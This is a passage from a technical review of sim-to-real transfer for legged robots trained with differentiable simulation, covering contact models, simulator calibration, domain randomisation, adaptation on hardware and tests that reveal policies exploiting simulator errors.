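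| Does the task using physics that the simulator gets right | The behaviour survives | Drone flight through forests |

These tendencies have exceptions. An exploit of the loss can also fail on hardware if it needs more torque than the real motors can supply, as might have happened with the somersaulting quadruped. The evidence that physics exploits fail on hardware is also weaker than it appears in the table, because Schwarke and colleagues tested the jumping policy in a second contact model, not on a robot.

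Failure on the real robot is weak evidence that a policy exploits a simulator error, because policies that don't exploit one can fail in the same way. Suppose that 20 out of 100 policies exploit an error in the physics and 90% of those fail on the robot, while 40% of the other 80 fail. Then 18 policies that exploit the error and 32 that don't would fail, so most of the failed policies would not be exploiting it.

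Muratore and colleagues used PPO in a single simulator to train policies to balance a ball on a plate and a pole on a cart. The policies worked in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. Muratore and colleagues warn that optimisers exploit simulator errors, but they suggest that these failures came from a wrong friction value for the ball machine and wear on a plastic gear in the cart. They tested neither explanation, so the cause remains unclear. In simulation, the same kind of policy was also sensitive to changes in friction and delay, which would be enough to make a policy fail even if it did not exploit simulator errors.

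A better test is to correct the suspected error in the simulator and train again. If the original policy did not rely on the error, the new one should produce the same behaviour with different forces or timing. Kang and colleagues, for example, still got a backflip after they gave the simulated legs their real mass. If the original policy exploited the error, the behaviour should disappear because it no longer improves the training objective. The quadruped jumped when trained on a springy floor but walked when trained with hard contact. The test requires several training runs, because random seeds can also change the motion, and it works only for errors that engineers have already identified.

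## Contact methods designed to transfer to hardware

Correcting a simulator error removes any advantage that a policy gained from it. Contact errors are harder to correct than errors in inertia or delay, because first-order training needs some softness. Some researchers keep a little softness in the simulation itself, while others simulate contact as accurately as they can and soften only the derivatives.

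### Fading in the contact force

In the 2024 comparison of contact models for a simulated quadruped, the policies with the smoothest gait had trained on a smoothed version of hard contact. The simulator calculates each contact force almost as it would for hard contact, then multiplies it by

s(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κd))

Here d is how deep the foot has sunk into the floor, with negative values for a gap, and κ is the contact stiffness. A foot exactly at floor level gets half the force. With κ = 300 per metre, a foot 1 cm above the floor gets 5% of the force and a foot 1 cm below it gets 95%. With κ = 50, the shares are 38% and 62%, so the floor pushes noticeably before the foot arrives. (The researchers give κ without a unit, but "per metre" fits the foot depths they measured.)

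First-order training uses the slope of s to find contacts. At 2 cm above the floor, the slope is about 10 per metre with κ = 50 but only 0.7 with κ = 300. The most promising variant in the 2024 comparison therefore started with a lower κ and raised it during training.

Bagajo and colleagues describe two advantages of this model. First, the simulation stays stable with longer time steps because the factor s never exceeds 1. A spring's force keeps growing as the bodies overlap more, so a stiff spring needs very short time steps. Second, the model works better with first-order gradients than random noise does, because noise leaves the derivative of each sample at zero, as in the example of the foot that had to clear a step.

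### Walking on a real ANYmal

Bagajo and colleagues trained a policy with SHAC on this contact model and transferred it zero-shot to an ANYmal D quadruped. To test the physics separately from the gradients, they first trained policies with PPO in their simulator and ran them in IsaacSim, an established simulator with hard contact. They switched to SHAC once those policies worked in IsaacSim.

SHAC did not learn to walk with the setup designed for PPO. Bagajo and colleagues had to replace reward terms that had no derivative and simplify the inertia of the robot's parts, partly by reducing it below its real value. The policy that walked on the real robot was trained with these deliberately inaccurate inertias. They modelled the motors with a simple controller that used measured parameters and a speed-dependent torque limit. A neural network with memory could also have modelled the motors, but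 it would have made the gradient calculation much more complex. They also randomly varied the simulated physics during training, and more variation slowed learning.

SHAC needed less than a tenth as many samples as PPO. The resulting gait was no better than gaits from established reinforcement learning methods, and training only on flat ground limited how high the robot lifted its feet. Bagajo and colleagues do not report the number of trials or falls, so the experiment shows that transfer is possible but not how reliable it is.

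*Learning Deployable Locomotion Control via Differentiable Simulation* (Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues, 2025) also reports zero-shot transfer of a quadruped policy trained entirely in a differentiable simulator. The two papers share most of their authors, including Bagajo, so the second is not an independent replication.

In a figure caption, Bagajo and colleagues say that policies trained with soft contact walk stably in simulation but do not transfer to real hardware. The evidence for the hardware failure is weak. In the text, they attribute the finding to the 2024 comparison, in which a soft-contact policy fell when it was moved to hard contact in simulation. That policy had also learned trampoline-like jumping rather than a stable walk. They describe no hardware trials with soft contact, so it is unclear whether anyone ran such a policy on ANYmal.

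### Averaging over nearby landings

Fast humanoid motions leave less room for error than a quadruped's walk. *Bundled Contact Gradients* uses the same contact model with a high κ and tries to reduce the noise that stiff contact adds to the gradient. The method acts only when a foot hits the ground with more than 400 N, which is more than the weight of the G1 humanoid. The simulator then does the following:

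1. It makes ten copies of the robot and shifts the foot in each copy at random, typically by about 1 cm in position and 2 cm/s in velocity.
2. It runs all ten copies for two control steps, each made up of four physics steps, and gives them the same motor commands.
3. After each control step, it averages their positions and velocities. The reward and the next command depend on this average.
4. It then continues with a single robot, starting from the averaged state.

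The gradient is also an average, so one extreme derivative has a weight of only one tenth. Averaging made the gradients from different simulated robots agree more closely during training on a jumping task. The method still needs a contact force that changes continuously, because averaging derivatives can't recover the effect of a discontinuity in the force.

The method softens the forward simulation somewhat, although the researchers say it does not. If the foot has stopped in five copies and is still falling at 1 m/s in the other five, the simulation continues with the average, a foot falling at 0.5 m/s. This happened in none of the copies and is roughly what softer ground would produce. Rewards also come from averaged states, so a policy could in principle exploit these states, but each hard landing triggers only two control steps of averaging, which limits the opportunity.

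### How contact stiffness affects transfer

*Bundled Contact Gradients* also contains the clearest test of how contact stiffness affects transfer. The researchers trained G1 policies to imitate four 15-second recordings of human motion, using the same method but different values of κ. They then ran each policy five times in MuJoCo as a sim-to-sim test, meaning that the policy runs in a second simulator with different physics. The table shows how many of the five runs ended in a fall, and how much deeper the feet sank on average in the training simulator than in MuJoCo.

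| κ | Run | Jump | Fight | Dance | Extra depth in training (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10.6 to 13.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 8.1 to 10.8 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.9 to 3.4 |

The effect is large and consistent across motions. But the five runs are repeated tests after training, so they do not show how much the result varies between training runs. The falls also do not prove exploitation. If a foot descends at 1 m/s, ground 1 cm higher than expected stops it 10 milliseconds early, and that alone could upset the balance of a fast-moving humanoid.

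At high stiffness, ordinary SHAC stalled at a low reward. With the averaging, it reached rewards comparable to PPO's with less than a tenth of the samples. After the move to MuJoCo, the robot's body parts were on average 34.1 cm from the recorded motion for running, against 42.8 cm with PPO, and 13.5 cm for fighting, against 34.3 cm. For dancing, the two methods had almost the same error.

On the jump, PPO had a slightly lower error (18.0 cm versus 18.6 cm), but its robot kept both feet on the ground. The average error barely reflects this degenerate solution, as with the humanoid that never lifted its leg. A 30 cm jump, for example, lasts about half a second and raises the body by an average of 20 cm over that time, so skipping the jump adds at most 0.7 cm to an error averaged over 15 seconds.

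The researchers then ran the policies trained with averaging on a real G1 without further training. They say the robot performed the motions successfully. The evidence, which they call qualitative, consists of videos without trial counts, fall rates or tracking errors. They do not report running a low-stiffness policy on the robot, so the evidence that dynamic humanoid motions need stiff contact in training comes from the MuJoCo test.

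### Accurate physics forward, softer physics backward

A simulator can also use different models for the motion and for its derivatives, as Zhang, Song and colleagues did for their quadruped swarm. At each step, the program calculates the next state with an accurate model and with a smoother one, and passes on

x = x_accurate + α (x_smooth − c)

where c has the same value as x_smooth, but the program treats it as a constant when it differentiates. The term in brackets is zero, so the simulation continues from the accurate state. The derivative of the bracket is not zero, so the backward pass uses α times the derivative of the smooth model.

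This removes the reward for exploiting soft physics, because the loss depends only on the accurate motion. (The forward simulator has errors of its own, and a policy can still exploit those.)

The drawback is that the resulting vector need not be the gradient of the loss. Take a robot that pushes a box with a force of p newtons. Friction holds the box still up to 1 N, and each further newton moves it 1 m. The box should move 2 m, and the loss is

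L = ½ (y − 2)² + ½ c p²

where y is the distance it moves and c now sets the cost of effort. With no push, the loss is 2 and the true derivative is zero, so gradient descent never starts. Suppose the backward model ignores the friction threshold and always assumes that one more newton moves the box one more metre. Its derivative at p = 0 is −2, so the force increases. With c = 0.1, training ends at 2.73 N with a loss of 0.41, which is the true optimum. With c = 1, it ends at 1.5 N with a loss of 2.25, which is worse than not pushing at all.

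With several parameters, the vector may not be the gradient of any function, so even very small steps may not reduce the loss. The designer can still check whether the loss falls, because the accurate model calculates it correctly.

### A single rigid body as the backward model

*Learning Quadruped Locomotion Using Differentiable Simulation* (Song, Kim and Scaramuzza, 2024) applied this approach to walking. Isaac Gym simulated the full robot, including its legs and contacts, while the backward model treated the robot as one rigid body pushed by forces at its feet. The backward model used smooth formulas to convert the policy's joint commands into motor torques, the torques into foot forces, and the forces into body acceleration.

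Song and colleagues set α to 0.9, so only about 8% of an effect remains after the 24 steps of a training window. This also keeps the gradient from growing too large. When they stopped correcting the rigid-body model's state with Isaac Gym's, the robot did not learn to walk at all. The model was therefore useful for derivatives but too crude to train on alone.

A single simulated robot learned to walk forward at 0.2 m/s within minutes, while PPO failed at this task with the same amount of data. On a harder task with several gaits and rough terrain, the method reached a final reward of −3.8 with four simulated robots, compared with −25.8 for PPO. With 1,024 robots, the rewards were almost equal, at −2.7 and −2.8, and so were the training times. The method's main advantage was therefore that it needed less data.

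Song and colleagues trained a policy with 64 simulated robots and ran it zero-shot on Mini Cheetah, a small quadruped. The robot walked forward and backward with different gaits and coped with unexpected forces and soft ground. They show snapshots and a video but give no trial counts.

Song and colleagues prescribed when and where each foot should touch the ground, because the rigid-body model provides no useful information about where to put the feet. The policy therefore did not have to discover a gait. The target for each foot is a point ahead of the hip, at a distance equal to the body's speed times half the time the foot spends on the ground. At 1 m/s and 0.2 seconds on the ground, that is 10 cm. These rules leave little room for hopping or somersaults, so they may partly explain why the policy behaved well on the robot.

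### Contact forces only in the backward pass

Paulus and colleagues kept the full robot in both models and added small contact forces across gaps in the backward pass only, a method they call contacts from distance. If these forces also acted in the forward simulation, a quadruped would hover above the floor. In the billiard example, the forces give gradient descent a direction for adjusting a shot that misses, without changing where the balls go in the forward simulation.

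They combined this with a method for making derivatives of stiff contact more accurate. The simulator calculates each step in two ways with different accuracy. If the results differ too much, it repeats the calculation with a shorter step. It therefore uses short steps during an impact and longer ones otherwise.

The control experiments were all simulated. In one, a tennis racket attached to a prosthetic arm had to deflect a ball towards a muscle-driven hand, which had to catch it and hold it at a target. The loss was only the ball's distance from the target, and the ball initially missed both hands. A gradient-based planner solved the task with contacts from distance and failed without them. A planner that tried random motions came close to solving it but had trouble controlling the hand precisely.

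Contacts from distance did not help much when the objects were already touching. In a task that required swapping two balls in a hand with 39 muscles, gravity kept the balls in contact with the fingers, and gradient-based planning succeeded without the artificial forces. The random planner had difficulty even with 1,024 samples per plan.

The only real-world data came from 550 tosses of a plastic cube onto a table. Paulus and colleagues used gradient descent to estimate the cube's side length, which was 10 cm, from its recorded motion. When the initial guess was 6 or 14 cm, training without contacts from distance stalled or made little progress, and adding them largely fixed this. The experiment shows that the derivatives help fit a simulator to real contact, but it did not test a trained controller on a robot.

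### Derivatives that let a planted foot move

An exact derivative of hard contact assumes that the type of contact stays the same. A foot at rest on the floor stays at rest after any sufficiently small change, so the derivative doesn't show whether lifting or sliding the foot might help. *DiffContact* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) keeps hard contact in the forward simulation and relaxes this assumption in the backward pass.

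The vertical part of the calculation shows how this works. For a foot of unit mass, let b be the vertical velocity it would have without the floor, λ the change in velocity that the floor causes, and σ = b + λ the actual velocity. Hard contact requires that neither λ nor σ is negative and that

λσ = 0

so the floor pushes only if the foot is not moving away. If b = −1, then λ = 1 and σ = 0, and the derivative of σ with respect to b is zero. Replacing the condition with λσ = ρ, where ρ is a small positive number, gives

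dσ/db = ½ (1 + b / √(b² + 4ρ))

With ρ = 0.1, the derivative for the planted foot is 0.08 instead of 0, so gradient descent can move toward lifting the foot by pushing down less. The derivative for a foot leaving the floor at b = 1 is 0.92 instead of 1. As ρ shrinks to zero, both derivatives approach their exact values.

An earlier method relaxed only this vertical condition, which helps with lifting a foot but not with letting it slip. Kim and colleagues also relax the friction law. They compared all three kinds of derivative on a simulated 45 kg quadruped. In the walking tasks, each kind used the same forward simulator, loss and training setup, with ten random seeds. The last row is from a separate simulated test, in which a controller replanned the motion 40 times a second while an external force pulled on the robot.

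| Simulated task | Exact derivative | Vertical force relaxed | Vertical force and friction relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot and pace with prescribed foot timing | Partly learned, more falls | Learned, but more falls on slippery ground | Learned |
| Walking with no prescribed gait | Not learned | Not learned | Learned |
| Average pull withstood | 81 N | 107 N | 272 N |

The exact derivative did worst in every row, even though it most faithfully describes how the simulated contact responds to small changes. Since only the derivatives differed, this is strong evidence that the relaxation helps. The policies without a prescribed gait stepped or slid their feet along the floor. The loss allowed both, so a designer who wanted steps would have to add a term for lifting the feet.

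One simulated robot and 100,000 samples were enough to train a trot, which took 1.8 minutes on a desktop processor. PPO first succeeded with 128 simulated robots, using about 10 million samples and taking 17.7 minutes. With enough simulated robots, the two methods tracked commanded speeds about equally well.

Kim and colleagues ran trotting, pacing and free-gait policies on the real quadruped without further training, in tests that were more informative than earlier ones in this line of work. The trotting robot crossed scattered debris and recovered its course after 14 sideways pushes. It also walked on a floor coated with boric acid, where it slipped several times without falling. The measured friction coefficient there was about 0.25, while the policy had trained only with coefficients between 0.4 and 1.0. The recorded speeds suggest that the robot stayed upright through all 14 pushes.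 Even if it did, the 95% upper limit on its fall rate under such pushes is about 19%.

They did not report hardware tests of PPO or the other two derivatives, so the table does not show which derivative produces the best policy for a real robot.

The relaxed derivative differs from the true gradient for reasons other than ρ. When a foot slides, the forward simulator, RaiSim, can deviate from the friction law used in the backward pass. RaiSim also takes 25 short steps for each motor command, while the backward pass treats them as one. The policies worked despite these mismatches, but so far the method covers only robots with point-like feet on flat ground.

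### Keeping the derivatives close to exact

Other recent work tries to simulate contact accurately and still get usable derivatives from the same model. *Ostrich* (Kučera and Zimmermann, 2026) presents a simulator that solves the equations of hard contact at each step and differentiates the solution directly, without differentiating through the solver's iterations.

Ostrich's physics was compared with a real 106 kg three-wheeled robot that drove over a wooden pallet 14 times. Four drives were used to fit the simulator and the other ten to test it. Replaying the recorded wheel commands in simulation gave a combined error in position and heading of 0.21 m for Ostrich, 0.32 m for MuJoCo and 0.27 m for a third simulator with spring-like contact. All three did worst on drives with many turns, probably because they share the same simple friction model.

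The larger difference was in the time step. Ostrich remained accurate with steps of 0.1 seconds, 50 times the longest step MuJoCo could use. A 6-second drive takes 60 steps instead of 3,000, which shortens the chain of Jacobians and saves memory.

In a simulated version of the pallet task, gradient descent had to find wheel commands that drove the robot past the obstacle and stopped it at a target. It succeeded in all 25 trials with Ostrich, in four with a differentiable version of MuJoCo and in two with the spring-contact simulator. Kučera and Zimmermann did not run the optimised commands on the real robot, so their hardware evidence supports only the accuracy of the forward simulation. They judged each simulator's commands using that simulator's own physics.

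Even with these derivatives, they could not use the true gradient on a longer task, 10 seconds over uneven terrain. It grew by a factor of about 1.13 per step, or roughly four million over 125 steps. They got useful directions from an approximate gradient that ignores how the contact points and surface directions shift within each step. The simulator also has no derivative for the start or end of a contact. This matters little for wheels that stay on the ground but would matter for grasping.

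Lu and Chen kept the derivatives close to exact in ∇Mimic, their motion-tracking method for the G1. The forward simulation uses MuJoCo's full contact model, and its derivatives typically agree with the measured effects of small changes to about one part in 100,000. Some derivatives are still unusable, such as when the robot's feet almost touch and the direction of the contact between them becomes extremely sensitive to their positions. In one batch that stopped a SHAC run, a single sample's gradient was two billion times the median.

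Lu and Chen freeze the most extreme geometric terms and limit each sample's gradient to three times the median of its batch. The limit affects between 9% and 21% of the samples in each update. Without it, all three training runs diverged. Correcting the derivatives of motors that had reached their force limit changed about a fifth of the gradients but did not improve learning.

They have not yet run the policies on a robot. They tested them in another program that computes the same MuJoCo physics, without noise or random variation, so this was not a standard sim-to-sim test. By their account, the first-order policies that have reached real legged robots used smoothed foot contact, a simplified backward model, or a softened contact derivative like the one in *DiffContact*. Nobody has yet shown on legged hardware whether a policy trained with nearly exact contact derivatives would transfer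 as well.

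## Calibration, varied training and tests before deployment

Engineers can also reduce the sim-to-real gap without changing how the simulator handles contact. They can fit the simulator's physical parameters to recordings of the real robot, train the policy in many slightly different simulators, or continue training with data from the robot itself. All three methods address errors in the simulated physics but don't fix an incomplete loss, so the policy still needs tests before deployment.

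### Fitting the simulator to recordings

Gradient descent can adjust the simulator instead of the policy, using derivatives with respect to friction, inertia and other physical quantities. The loss is then the difference between the simulated motion and the robot's recorded motion under the same commands.

Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification*, calibrated the simulation of a motor from miniPi, a small two-legged robot. They fixed the motor to a table, attached a rod of known mass and inertia, and recorded how the motor responded to varied position commands. They cut the recording into segments of four 1-millisecond steps and started each simulated segment from the measured state to keep integration errors from building up. They used gradient descent through MJX to adjust the motor's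 dry friction, damping and rotor inertia. On a recording not used in the fit, the calibrated model's mean squared error was about one eighth that of a motor model without friction or damping.

They also trained one walking policy with each motor model and ran both on the real robot, ten times for 7 seconds each. The policy trained with the fitted values walked 1.64 m on average and turned 27 degrees off course, compared with 1.12 m and 109 degrees for the policy trained without them. The improvement is large, but the comparison used only one policy per model and a baseline without joint friction, so it doesn't show that gradient descent found better values than another fitting method would have.

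Gradients may offer no advantage when there are only a few parameters to fit. Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, fitted three parameters of a different motor with gradient descent and with an evolution strategy. Both methods took about 1.4 minutes and reached the same average position error, 8.73 milliradians. Gradient descent could also train a neural network motor model with about 1,200 weights, which lowered the error to 7.54 milliradians. Kovalev and colleagues consider gradient-free search impractical at that size but did not test it.

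Gradient descent also needs a reasonable starting point. *NeuralSim* (Heiden, Millard and colleagues, 2020) found that it often settled on the wrong link lengths for a simulated double pendulum, a problem with only two unknowns. Restarting from many points near the best fit so far largely solved this. *RigPI* (2026) also reports that gradient-based fitting is sensitive to starting values and parameter bounds. According to *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026), recent work favours search methods that sample the simulator's outcomes without using gradients.

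### A perfect fit with the wrong friction

Calibration can have degenerate solutions of its own. Suppose an engineer measures friction by letting a block slide to rest. With starting speed v and friction coefficient μ, it slides a distance of

d = v² / (2μg)

where g is 9.81 m/s². The real coefficient is 0.4 and the block starts at 2 m/s, so it slides 0.51 m. However, the speed sensor reads 0.2 m/s too high, and the engineer enters 2.2 m/s in the simulator. Gradient descent then adjusts μ until the simulated block also slides 0.51 m, which happens at μ = 0.484. The loss is zero, but the friction is 21% too high.

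The error reappears at other speeds:

| Real speed (m/s) | Sensor reading (m/s) | Real distance (m) | Simulated distance with μ = 0.484 (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 2.04 | 1.86 |

No single value of μ fits all three distances, so calibrating on all three would leave a visible error. If the engineer also let the sensor's offset vary, the fit would recover both the coefficient of 0.4 and the offset of 0.2 m/s.

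Testing at extra speeds does not help if the sensor instead reads 10% too high at every speed. The fitted coefficient is again 0.484, and the simulated distance now matches at all speeds because the errors in v² and μ cancel. The mistake shows up only in a different kind of test, such as placing the block on a slope. The simulated block would stay at rest up to 26 degrees, while the real one would start to slide at 22 degrees (assuming the same coefficient at rest and while sliding). A policy that learned to brake as hard as the simulated floor allows would slip on the real floor.

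Repeating the fit does not reveal such an error, because every run would converge on 0.484. Consistent results are therefore weak evidence that the values are correct. Kovalev and colleagues got nearly identical motor parameters in 25 runs with different starting values, which shows that the optimiser was reliable but not that the parameters match the real motor.

A wrong value can also compensate for an error in the simulator, as it did when Shu and colleagues fitted springs using an unfinished solver. In a more serious case, described in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) used CMA-ES to estimate the friction under a two-legged robot from data recorded in a second simulator. The true coefficient was 0.25, but the estimate was 0.89, and policies trained with it failed every test on the slippery ground. They do not explain the error, but the friction value may have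 compensated for other differences between the two simulators.

Better experiments reduce this risk. *Physical AI* recommends fast reversals to measure motor response, controlled pushes for friction and loaded lifts for inertia, because the effects of these quantities may be hard to tell apart in ordinary motions. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* chooses test motions automatically. It gives higher scores to motions that provide more information about the parameters and show a distinct effect for each one. Engineers should also keep some recordings out of the fit, preferably at different speeds and loads.

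### Learning a correction

Fitting μ cannot help much if the simulator's friction law has the wrong form. In NeuralSim, Heiden and colleagues placed small neural networks inside a differentiable simulator to correct individual forces. They tested this on recordings of a robot arm pushing flat objects across a surface. After they tuned the ordinary parameters, the simulated objects still ended up far from where the real ones did.

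Heiden and colleagues then added a network that adjusts the sideways friction force on the object. Its inputs include the object's position and speed and the contact with the pushing tip. The recordings contained no measurements of this force, so they trained the network on the error in the object's motion, passing the gradient back through the physics to the network's weights. The corrected simulation followed the real pushes much more closely. They used only pushes at constant velocity, so the test does not show whether the correction works when the arm accelerates.

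A flexible correction can also fit noise or hide a mistake elsewhere. Kovalev and colleagues tried the most flexible motor model possible, with a separate adjustable torque at every time step. Its average position error was 2.86 milliradians when the loss measured only position, but rose to about 10 milliradians when the loss also included the noisy speed measurements. That was worse than the three-parameter model, whose error was almost the same with either loss.

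### Domain randomisation

Calibration always leaves some uncertainty. Domain randomisation trains the policy to cope with it by drawing quantities such as friction, mass, motor strength and delay from chosen ranges for each simulated attempt. Training then maximises

E[J(θ, ξ)]

where J is the return of a policy with weights θ in a simulator with physical parameters ξ, and E is the average over the ranges. Besides reducing simulation optimisation bias, this discourages exploits that need one exact parameter value.

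For example, suppose a gait exploits a vibration that builds up only when the contact stiffness is within 1% of 12,000 N/m. If training draws the stiffness evenly from a range of 20% on either side, the exploit works in one simulator out of 20. If it scores nothing in the others, it has to score more than 20 times as much as an ordinary gait there to be worth learning.

Trampoline-like jumping does not depend on an exact stiffness. For the 30 kg robot on the spring-damper floor, the damping ratio is about 0.006 at a stiffness of 8,000 N/m and 0.004 at 16,000 N/m, so every floor in this range returns nearly all the energy of a landing. The best timing differs from floor to floor, but a policy that can detect contact could adjust. Domain randomisation therefore misses an error that every sampled simulator shares, which here is the low damping. Including floors with realistic damping would help,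 but an engineer who knew the damping was wrong could correct it directly.

Many policies receive a history of observations, from which they can infer the current friction or load. This usually improves performance, but it may weaken the protection against exploits, because a policy could learn to recognise the simulators in which an exploit works and use it only there.

### The cost of wide ranges

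Wider ranges are more likely to include the real robot, but they can make the policy too cautious. Suppose a policy has to stop without slipping on every floor with a friction coefficient between 0.2 and 0.8, and it can't tell the floors apart. It must brake at no more than 2 m/s², so it needs about 1 m to stop from 2 m/s, even on the floor with the most grip, where 25 cm would be enough.

Dai and colleagues found a more extreme case with TRON 1, a two-legged robot that weighs about 19 kg. They trained policies in Isaac Sim over either a narrow or a wide range of conditions, then tested them in MuJoCo, either with a 15 kg load or on ground with a friction coefficient of 0.25. The narrow range included loads of up to 3 kg and friction coefficients from 0.4 to 1.2, while the wide range included loads of up to 20 kg and coefficients from 0.05 to 1.5. The table gives average success rates over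 three training runs.

| Training method | 15 kg load | Slippery ground |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow ranges | 3% | 54% |
| Wide ranges | 0% | 0% |
| Wide ranges, conditions inferred from past observations | 70% | 95% |
| Load and friction fitted to data | 96% | 0% |
| Further training in a learned model | 97% | 99% |

The policies trained on wide ranges crouched deeply, and under the load the robot walked on its knees. Dai and colleagues counted this as a failure because they wanted upright walking. Randomisation encouraged this degenerate solution because a low body is stable under many conditions, and the reward penalised it only weakly. According to the published weights, lowering the body by 20 cm subtracts 0.04 per step and resting two knees on the ground subtracts 0.5, while following the commanded velocity perfectly adds 2.25.

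Designers can also widen the ranges gradually, whenever the policy performs well enough in the current ones. OpenAI spent months using this method to train a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. *Physical AI* reports that in ten real trials, the hand solved cubes that needed 15 face rotations six times and the hardest cubes, which needed 26, twice.

### Searching for difficult physics with gradients

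Random sampling may rarely produce the conditions in which a policy fails. Koning (2024), in *Gradient based adversarial domain randomization*, used a differentiable simulator to search for them. The policy learns with PPO, so only the search uses first-order gradients. At regular intervals during an attempt, the program does the following:

1. It simulates the next eight steps and adds a value function's estimate of the reward after them.
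2. It differentiates this total with respect to the physical parameters.
3. It moves the parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the reward, within set limits.
4. It continues the attempt with the more difficult physics.

Koning tested this on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up and balance, varying its mass and length. Over a grid of 256 combinations, success rates were higher on average than with ordinary randomisation for all three sampling distributions tested. The gain was largest for a distribution that rarely produced difficult combinations and small for a narrow Gaussian.

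The experiment used no physical robot, and a pendulum has no contacts that could make the derivatives misleading. Koning describes the method as difficult to tune and, in some configurations, much slower than ordinary randomisation. Training for the worst case can also lower average performance. If a policy exploits a particular parameter value, the search would move away from that value only if the derivative showed that the reward falls nearby. The search can't find an error that no parameter controls, such as a cable left out of the simulator or a flexible part modelled as rigid.

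### Ten minutes of practice in shoes

Data from the robot can correct for effects that the simulator leaves out. In *SHOES*, Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) adapted a Unitree Go2 quadruped to wearing shoes, which change its grip, weight and leg length. They trained a barefoot policy with PPO on 4,096 simulated robots, then froze its roughly 190,000 weights.

Adaptation trains only about 5,600 additional parameters, also with PPO. Most belong to a small network that rescales and shifts the signals in the policy's last hidden layer, depending on the current observation. The rest mainly apply a fixed linear correction to the motor commands. These additions have no effect at the start, so the robot begins with its original gait. Adaptation lasts 30,000 steps, or ten minutes of movement at 50 steps per second.

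In simulation, Tsuruhara and colleagues measured speed in the commanded direction as a percentage of the barefoot policy's speed. Shoes reduced it to 67.0%, and adaptation raised it to 93.5% on average over six runs. Training only the network or only the linear correction improved it much less.

The reported results on the real robot are for one command, walking backward at 0.3 m/s. With shoes, the robot walked at 0.10 m/s before adaptation and 0.25 m/s afterwards. The barefoot robot reached only 0.15 m/s, so adaptation probably also corrected part of the sim-to-real gap that existed without shoes. The number of repeated trials is not reported.

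The reward during adaptation measured only how well the robot followed its commands. When Tsuruhara and colleagues kept the original terms for posture and gait, the policy tended to stand still or walk too cautiously. A simpler reward leaves more behaviour unspecified, but the design limits how far the small network can change the policy. In a simulated run without this limit, the policy learned a shortcut that avoided falling but did not improve speed.

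The robot completed its training without an emergency intervention. But it could not get up on its own after a fall, so the method is impractical for shoes that often make it fall.

### Training in a model learned from the robot

The learned model in the table above comes from a different approach to adaptation. For each condition, Dai and colleagues collected about 30 minutes of data from the real TRON 1, using 20 different policies. They used the data to update a neural network already trained in simulation to predict the robot's motion. They then used PPO to continue training the walking policy on the network's predictions, without using the robot again.

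The original policy failed all five real trials with the 15 kg load and all five on oiled ground. After adaptation, the robot succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on oil. These are large improvements, but with so few trials, the 95% confidence intervals for the adapted robot's success rates are about 28 to 99% with the load and 48 to 100% on oil. Dai and colleagues did not report hardware tests of the other methods in the table.

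Policies can also exploit errors in a learned model. For example, a network trained on data from a single policy predicted steady walking for another policy that immediately collapsed in the ordinary simulator. Training on data from many policies made the predictions more reliable. Dai and colleagues also trained several prediction heads and penalised the walking policy for entering states where their predictions disagreed. In a simulated test on slippery ground, removing this penalty reduced the success rate from 93.6% to 77.6%. Making the penalty ten times stronger reduced the rate to 60.4%, probably because the policy then explored too little.

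Neither this method nor SHOES used first-order gradients to train or adapt the base policy. In the work described here, the evidence for first-order adaptation on hardware comes mainly from drone experiments that updated policies through a corrected differentiable simulator.

### Tests before deployment

A policy can still depend on an unnoticed error after all of this training. Different tests detect different causes, and most check only the physics.

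| Test | Incomplete loss | Wrong physics | Misleading gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller time steps and tighter solver tolerances | No | Numerical errors | No |
| Altered contact parameters | No | Reliance on particular contact settings | No |
| Sim-to-sim test | No | Errors that the simulators do not share | No |
| Logs of penetration and energy | No | Deep overlap or unexplained energy | No |
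| Log of joint limits | Sometimes | Motion beyond a limit | No |
| Inspection of the motion | Yes, if the fault is visible | Conspicuous exploits | Sometimes, if the motion is clearly poor |
| Comparison of derivatives with small changes | No | No | Yes, in many cases |

*Physical AI* recommends replaying a sample of successful motions with smaller time steps, tighter tolerances and altered contact parameters, and discarding behaviours that stop working. These changes reveal different errors. When the 30 kg robot on its springs is simulated with explicit Euler integration, halving the time step from 5 to 2.5 milliseconds reduces the false energy gain per bounce from about 85% to 37%, so a policy that relied on this gain would jump noticeably lower. With a better integrator, the springy floor returns nearly all the energy at either time step, so halving the step does not show that the policy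 relies on the bounce. Raising the damping from 3 to 600 newton-seconds per metre does show this, because it stops the bounce.

For a walking robot, it is better to let the policy choose new commands during the replay, because fixed commands can make even a robot with a sound gait fall after a small change in the physics. A failure with smaller time steps is especially informative because that change should make the simulation more accurate, whereas a failure with different friction may only mean that the policy cannot handle a slippery floor.

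A sim-to-sim test runs a policy in a second simulator, which changes many parts of the simulation at once. The humanoid policies trained with softer contact usually fell when tested in MuJoCo. But two simulators can share an error. If both use the relaxed friction law that lets one object drag another across a gap, a policy that exploits the dragging may pass. The second simulator should use a different contact model where possible.

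Logs can reveal an exploit that doesn't cause a failure. Penetration, the depth to which bodies overlap, shows whether a policy is using the floor as a spring. For energy, a useful check is

E(t₂) − E(t₁) ≤ W

where E is the robot's mechanical energy and W is the work its motors do between times t₁ and t₂. On rigid, stationary ground, a violation means that the simulator has supplied energy. This calculation should leave out energy stored in the simulated floor. Otherwise, the books balance when the floor throws the robot back into the air, and the jump looks legitimate.

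In a log of joint limits, a joint that moves beyond its limit indicates a physics error. If a joint rests against its limit, the pose may be physically possible but unwanted, like that of the humanoid that walked with its torso twisted at the waist. The log can then help someone find the missing term in the loss, but only a person who knows how the robot should walk can judge whether the pose is wrong.

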